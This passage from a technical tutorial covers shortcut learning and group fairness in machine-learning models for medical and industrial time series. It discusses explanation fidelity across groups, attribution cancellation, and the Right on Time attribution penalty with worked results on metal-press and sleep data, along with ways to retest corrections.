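The method shows whether a shortcut exists but not how much of the gap it causes. It also needs a group large enough to measure the gap reliably in each network, since noise in those measurements can hide a real correlation. Brown and colleagues demonstrated it only on X-rays and skin photographs, and *ShortKit-ML*, a later toolkit for detecting shortcuts, also works on medical images. Heart traces would be a natural next test because they reveal sex clearly. For the fever model, the method would correctly find no shortcut, since changing the encoding cannot restore readings that nobody took.

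### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Using explanations to compare groups assumes that they are equally faithful for each group. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked how often surrogate models matched the original model's predictions in each group, using four tabular datasets, including one on deaths in intensive care. Agreement differed by up to 7% between groups, and for some disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average.

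A surrogate can match a model well on average but poorly for one group, just as a low average error can hide a high error for one group. A poor match can also make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a model flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B, while its surrogate flags 30% and 28%. Anyone who studied only the surrogate would see a difference of 2 points instead of 10. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in this difference always equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups, here 8 points. Giving more weight to the worse-matched group when training the surrogate reduced the problem in some cases but did not remove it.

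An analyst who uses attributions instead of a surrogate can run the removal test described earlier on each group separately. If, in group A but not in group B, removing the highest-ranked readings changes the predictions much more than removing random ones, comparing the two groups' attributions means little.

### Differences that cancel out

Equal outputs can hide large differences in how a model reaches them. The table gives invented average attributions for patients who died.

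| Input | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.30 | 0.18 | +0.12 |
| Laboratory results | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.48 | +0.02 |

The model gives both groups nearly the same score. But if laboratory results are late one night and contribute nothing to the scores, the scores become 0.30 for group A and 0.18 for group B (assuming the inputs do not interact), and the model may start to miss more deaths in group B.

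Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure this with a cancellation ratio:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\bigl|\sum_i \Delta_i\bigr|}{\sum_i |\Delta_i|}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in the average attribution of input $i$ among people with the same outcome. In the table, $C = 1 - 0.02/0.22 = 0.91$, so 91% of the difference cancels out. The researchers compared each group with the average for everyone, using photographs of skin lesions and scans of the eye. In networks trained to give equal outputs, the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83. Their attributions refer to the network's internal features, so they show that differences cancel but not which part of a picture is responsible.

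Popoola and Sheppard consider a model unfair if it reasons differently about different groups, even if its outputs are equal. In medicine, whether this is unfair depends on why the reasoning differs, because a disease can produce different signs in different groups, and a good model should then rely on different inputs. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that explanations computed after training can never certify that a model is fair.

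A high ratio can also arise by chance. With thousands of readings and a small group, each average differs slightly at random, and these differences add up in the denominator but largely cancel in the numerator. The analyst can check for this by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among people with the same outcome and recomputing the differences. Only differences clearly larger than the shuffled ones are worth explaining.

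## Correcting the model and testing the correction

A remedy works only if it fits the cause of the failure. For example, penalising the fever model for using group membership would not help, because the model misses fevers that nobody measured. The table lists the main remedies to consider once a test has confirmed the cause.

| Cause | Remedy | Cost | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut in the training data | Remove it, or balance the data so that it no longer predicts the label | Lost records or new recordings | Real evidence disappears along with the shortcut |
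| Too few readings for some people | Collect more | Staff time or new sensors | More false alarms |
| A shortcut that has to stay in the data, at a known place or frequency | Penalise the model for relying on it | Expert time and slower training | The model turns to another shortcut or ignores real evidence |
| A model that suits some cases badly | Choose another model, for all cases or only for those | Training and comparing many models | Errors rise elsewhere |
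| A risk region where no available model is reliable | Withhold predictions | Staff have to judge these cases alone | The people who most need a prediction may not get one |

### Changing the data

Removing a shortcut can waste data. Cutting the emotion recordings to 20 seconds removed the padding but also discarded a third of every 30-second recording.

Balancing is limited by the size of the smallest group. Delzer and Bender tested corrections on two-class training sets of 800 images. In one version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images. Each class had 392 images that followed the pattern and 8 that didn't, so a balanced set could contain only 8 images for each of the four combinations of class and shortcut, or 32 in total. A developer could keep all 800 and give the rare images more weight, much as the intensive-care study reweighted patients by age. But each rare image would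 have to count 49 times as much as a common one, so one mislabelled image could badly distort training, and a large network may memorise the rare images.

If no real examples of the missing cases exist, the developer can make them. In the method that worked most consistently for Delzer and Bender, a program generates counterfactuals that change the model's prediction, and an expert checks whether the true label has changed too. If only the shortcut has changed, the altered example is added to the training data with its original label. For a machine, such an example might be a force curve altered to look like a faster stroke but still labelled as a good part. Delzer and Bender tested the method only on images, and it may be harder to alter a force curve in a plausible way.

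Kjærnli and colleagues studied an electricity demand forecaster that did badly on 13 test series in which demand suddenly jumped to a higher level, a pattern that was rare in the training data. They added a similar jump to every training series and retrained the model on the altered series alone. The median scaled error on the 13 series fell from 6.49 to 2.24. The mean fell only from 34.2 to 31.4, because a few of the series also had a long stretch near zero before the jump, which the altered training data did not reproduce. Training on the original and altered series together gave a slightly worse median of 2.82.

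They did not report the retrained model's error on ordinary demand, and that error may well have risen. They also designed the jump after looking at the test series, so a fair test would need new series.

Taking more readings in group B would help the fever model catch short fevers, but it would also cause more false alarms. A two-hour fever can't fall between readings taken every two hours, so nurses would need to take only 12 readings a day in group B, rather than the 24 that group A gets. The model raises an alarm on any high reading, so if 0.5% of readings are too high by mistake, going from 6 to 12 readings a day would raise the share of healthy patients with a false alarm each day from about 3% to 6%.

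### Choosing another model or withholding predictions

Models with nearly the same accuracy can have different weaknesses. In their study of emergency admissions, Liu and colleagues generated many such models and chose one with small error gaps between groups defined by race and sex. Their measures of unfairness improved by 54% to 58% on American data, where AUROC fell only from 79.0 to 78.6, and by 18% to 22% on data from Singapore.

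The fairer American model would find 10 more of every 1,000 patients who needed admission and wrongly flag 13 more of every 1,000 who did not. That seems a good trade if a false alarm does little harm. But these models were logistic regressions on tables, and training hundreds of neural networks on time series would take far more computation. A developer can also use different models for different cases, as the traffic rule did by switching to the historical average at weekends.

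If no model works in a risk region, the hospital can withhold predictions there. In the intensive-care study, that would have left out some of the sickest patients. Before withholding predictions, the hospital should check whether one group of patients makes up most of the region, since that group would lose most of the model's benefit.

### Penalising reliance on a marked region

When a developer knows where a shortcut is but can't remove it, *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2025) uses that knowledge during training. The method works for classification and forecasting, although *PhysAttNet* (2026) notes that such training is still comparatively rare in forecasting.

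1. Explain the model. The developer computes integrated gradients for each training series, with all zeros as the reference input. For a forecast, the developer averages the attributions over all its steps.
2. Mark the wrong region. An expert marks the readings that should not matter. The mark $a_t$ is 1 for those readings and 0 for the rest.
3. Add a penalty to the training loss and train the model with it.

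For a region in time, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{time}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_t \bigl(a_t(x)\,e_t(x)\bigr)^2$$

where $D$ is the number of series and $e_t(x)$ is the attribution of reading $t$. If a marked reading has an attribution of 0.6, it adds 0.36 to the inner sum. Halving the attribution reduces this to 0.09. Attributions outside the marked region add nothing.

A hum that runs through the whole recording has no region in time to mark. For such shortcuts, Kraus and colleagues treat the attributions as a series in their own right, take its Fourier transform $\hat e$ and penalise the marked frequencies:

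$$L_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_k \Bigl[\bigl(\hat a^{\text{re}}_k\,\mathrm{Re}\,\hat e_k\bigr)^2 + \bigl(\hat a^{\text{im}}_k\,\mathrm{Im}\,\hat e_k\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The real and imaginary parts, $\mathrm{Re}$ and $\mathrm{Im}$, together give the strength and timing of frequency $k$, and the expert can mark each part separately. The full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{time}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{freq}}$$

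where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for wrong predictions. If the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are too small, the shortcut survives. If they are too large, the model may give up useful evidence as well.

Training takes longer because each training step has to differentiate the attributions as well as the predictions. Kraus and colleagues found the extra computation manageable. For forecasts, averaging the attributions can hide the influence of a marked reading. If the reading raises one forecast step and lowers another by the same amount, its average attribution is zero and it is not penalized.

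The marks can come from an expert, a simple rule or an automatic search. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) finds artifacts by grouping recordings with similar attributions, and applies this method to ECG recordings with deliberately added noise. Delzer and Bender found that this kind of grouping works poorly when the shortcut is complex or when very few examples contradict it.

### Is the Fourier transform of an attribution an attribution to frequencies?

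The Fourier transform of a model's attributions can include a frequency that has no effect on the model's output. For example, a model that averages four readings outputs 3 when the readings are 4, 2, 4 and 2. With a reference of zero, the attributions are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. These alternate, so their Fourier transform has a component at the alternating frequency. But the output would also be 3 if every reading were 3, so the alternation contributes nothing. Penalising that frequency would therefore penalise a dependence the model doesn't have.

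The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a model adds the first and third readings, subtracts the second and fourth, and divides the result by four. For readings of 1, −1, 1 and −1, ordinary integrated gradients assign every reading an attribution of 0.25. The Fourier transform of these equal attributions is zero at the alternating frequency, which is the only frequency the model uses.

Kraus and colleagues avoid the second mistake, at least in this example, by changing the formula. They multiply the gradients by the absolute difference between each reading and the reference, which gives attributions of 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. This doesn't affect the time penalty, which squares each attribution. It also doesn't help with the first mistake, where all the readings are positive.

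Kechris and colleagues properly attribute a model's output to frequencies by taking gradients with respect to the frequencies themselves. For the averaging model, this gives the average level a score of 3 and the alternation a score of 0. They also checked their scores by deleting the highest-scoring inputs to their heart-rate model. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of readings.

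The cruder penalty still helped in many tests. On sleep recordings with a planted frequency, it raised a convolutional network's test accuracy from 27% to 45%, compared with 62% when the training data had no shortcut. Kraus and colleagues did not test whether a proper frequency attribution would bring accuracy closer to 62%.

### The metal press

Kraus and colleagues also recorded data with a natural shortcut, because planted shortcuts are easy to mark exactly. A high-speed press punches and draws parts from a strip of sheet metal, and a sensor records a force curve for each stroke. The model must distinguish normal from defective strokes. The dataset has 2,264 strokes from 12 runs, with one normal and one defective run at each of six speeds between 80 and 225 strokes per minute. The researchers produced defects by changing the hardness of the springs that hold the sheet down, which made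 the parts tear.

The stroke rate doesn't affect quality, but it changes friction and therefore the shape of the curve. The training data contained normal strokes only at the three lowest stroke rates and defective strokes only at the three highest. The test data had the opposite pattern, so a model that used only the stroke rate would misclassify every test stroke.

The results are averages over five training runs of a convolutional network.

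| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Standard deviation on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 66% | 14 points |
| Penalty on two regions | 96% | 78% | 5 points |
| Penalty on four regions | 95% | 82% | 6 points |
| Normal and defective strokes at the same speeds | 97% | 95% | 1 point |

The researchers first marked the start and end of the drawing step, where friction varies with speed. The new attributions highlighted other parts of the curve that also depend on speed. The researchers then marked when the plate holding the sheet touches down and lifts off, which brought the marked share of the curve to 27%. With only five runs and this much variation, the rise from 78% to 82% could be due to chance.

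#### What the remaining gap suggests

The 82% and 95% figures come from different test data, so the 13-point gap between them doesn't measure how much of the shortcut is left. The model in the last row was trained on strokes at 80, 150 and 200 per minute and tested on both classes at 100, 175 and 225. Only three runs, with 579 strokes, are in both test sets. Comparing the two models on those runs would be fairer.

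Part of the gap may still come from speed. A stroke at 80 per minute lasts 2.8 times as long as one at 225, so the sensor takes more readings of it. The researchers converted every curve to 4,096 points, so the fine detail of the whole curve could still depend on speed, and marking a few regions would not remove that dependence.

The penalty may also have suppressed real evidence. The researchers created the defects by changing the springs that hold the sheet, and two of the marked regions are the moments when those springs start and stop pressing. One could test this by training a model with and without the penalty on data that covers both classes at the same speeds. If the penalty lowered accuracy on that data, the marked regions must contain useful information.

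A factory that can record both kinds of stroke at the same speeds should probably do that before trying a penalty. It would have to make some torn parts on purpose, but an expert would not have to find every trace of speed.

### Two shortcuts in the sleep data

Kraus and colleagues planted two shortcuts in a dataset of sleep recordings to see what happens when an expert finds only one. They replaced part of each training series with a wave whose frequency depended on the class, and added another such wave to the whole series. The test data contained neither wave.

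| What the penalty covered | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 10% |
| The region in time | 94% | 24% |
| The frequency | 100% | 4% |
| Both | 47% | 48% |
| No shortcuts in the training data | 68% | 62% |

When only one shortcut was penalised, the network could still use the other. With only the time region penalised, its test accuracy was 24%, close to the 27% of a network trained with only the frequency shortcut. Penalising only the frequency gave an accuracy of 4%, worse than with no correction. This is also well below chance, which is at least 11% because the task has fewer than ten classes.

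A network trained on clean data reached only 68% accuracy on its own training data, so one that reached 94% or 100% on the altered data must still have been using a shortcut. Developers rarely know how accurate a model could be without shortcuts, but near-perfect training accuracy on a hard task after a correction should make them suspicious.

A forecaster of energy data had a milder version of the same problem. Its squared error was 0.74 when the training data contained both shortcuts. The time penalty alone reduced the error to 0.61, the frequency penalty alone to 0.55, and the two penalties together to 0.47. Without shortcuts in the training data, the error was 0.26.

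### Few marks and wrong marks

An expert may not have time to mark thousands of series, so Kraus and colleagues repeated the tests that had one shortcut planted in the time domain, with only some of the series marked.

| Data and measure | No marks | 5% of series marked | All marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, accuracy | 10% | 53% | 54% |
| Machine faults, accuracy | 74% | 88% | 93% |
| Energy, squared error | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
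| Transformer temperature (ETTM1), squared error | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Using 5% of the marks gave most of the benefit in the first three datasets but none in the last. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) also reports poorer results with few marks. On images of digits with a planted shortcut, accuracy in the worst-affected group under a simple gradient penalty fell rapidly as the number of marked images decreased.

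Kraus and colleagues also added wrong marks on random readings or frequencies, and performance fell only slightly when up to 10% of the marks were wrong. But random mistakes differ from one series to the next, so they probably do little to stop the model from using any particular piece of evidence. The test provides little evidence about repeated mistakes, which an expert who misunderstands the process will make in every series. If the expert marked the part of the force curve where the metal tears, the penalty would teach the model to ignore the defect itself.

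### Why a clean heatmap does not prove a correction

After the correction, the press model's attributions were small in the marked regions because the training loss penalised large attributions there. The small attributions therefore show only that the optimisation worked. A heatmap is useful evidence about a model when the model has not been trained to produce it.

Small attributions also don't guarantee that the model ignores the region. Suppose every training series of one class has a spike of height 1, and the model's response to a spike of height $h$ is

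$$F(h) = 16\,h^2(1-h)^2$$

At $h = 1$, the output is 0, the same as with no spike, so integrated gradients assign the spike an attribution of 0. The gradient there is also 0. But a spike half as high raises the output from 0 to 1. The formula is contrived, but a network with millions of weights can look insensitive at the training values and still react to other values in many ways.

Ghitu and colleagues address this by penalising the steepest gradient that they can find near each training example, not just the gradient at the example itself:

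$$\max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon}\ \bigl\lVert m \odot \nabla F(x + m \odot \xi) \bigr\rVert$$

Here $m$ marks the irrelevant inputs, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\xi$ is a change to those inputs, with size less than $\epsilon$. In the spike example, the search would find a gradient of about −3 at a height of 0.8.

On photographs of skin lesions, the simple gradient penalty raised accuracy in the worst group from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy across the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. The network had become insensitive to the relevant parts of the picture as well as the irrelevant ones, and its attributions in the marked region would not have revealed this problem. One version of the stricter penalty, which tests random changes to the marked inputs, raised worst-group accuracy to 78.2% and average accuracy to 87.3%, so improving the worst group did not require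 lowering the average.

### Retesting the corrected model

Since the heatmap can't settle the matter, the developer has to test the model's behaviour in several ways.

1. Test it on data without the shortcut, ideally from another machine or hospital. If there are none, swap the marked part between recordings from different classes and check that the predictions stay the same.
2. Use an explanation method that played no part in the training. After a penalty on integrated gradients, the developer could delete the marked readings or filter out the marked frequency and measure how much the predictions change.
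3. Try new shifts. The press model should face speeds outside the range of 80 to 225 strokes per minute and springs or tools that it has not seen.
4. Compare the errors of every group before and after, at the threshold that staff use.
5. Compare overall accuracy with that of the original model and of a model retrained without the correction. Retraining alone can change the result, as the 14-point standard deviation of the uncorrected press model shows, so each version needs several seeds.

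The developer should also count how many wrong predictions the correction fixed and how many correct ones it broke. A rise in accuracy from 66% to 82% on 100 cases could mean that 16 were fixed and none broken, or that 30 were fixed and 14 broken. If most of the 14 belong to one group, the correction has created a new gap in error rates between groups.

#### Choosing the strength of the correction

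The developer needs some clean data even before the final test. In an earlier version of *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) state that the planted shortcuts were absent from both the validation and the test data. They used the validation data to choose the penalty's weight, so they could see which weight worked best on clean series.

A developer whose validation data contain the shortcut would probably choose a model that relies on it. In the image sets that Delzer and Bender used, 196 of the 200 validation images followed the shortcut, so a model that used only the shortcut would score 98% and beat one that ignored it and was right 90% of the time. Checking accuracy for each group separately hardly helps, because each rare group has only two validation images and can only score 0%, 50% or 100%.

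Clean validation data can also make simpler remedies work, such as stopping training when accuracy on that data stops improving. This is easy enough to try first. On the machine-fault data, it gave one network a test accuracy of 91% and a second only 67%, compared with 93% and 98% when they were trained with the penalty.

### Corrections that do harm elsewhere

Several of the corrections described earlier helped in one setting but hurt in another. For example, the traffic add-on raised the error at weekends, and a stronger weight penalty made the wind power models less consistent with physics on turbulence.

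Corrections for unfairness have the same problem. Liu and colleagues cite an empirical study in which about half of the methods for reducing unfairness lowered accuracy, and in a quarter of cases fairness also got worse. In their tests, one competing method reduced the error gaps more than theirs did, but mostly by performing poorly for every group, so a hospital that compared only the gaps would have chosen it.

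An average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a correction lowers the miss rate from 30% to 20% in a group with 900 cases and raises it from 20% to 40% in a group with 100. The hospital would miss 220 cases instead of 290, but misses in the smaller group would rise from 20 to 40. The hospital and its patients should decide whether to accept that trade-off. The developer could first try to avoid it by keeping the old model for the smaller group, if group membership is known and the law allows using it to choose the model.
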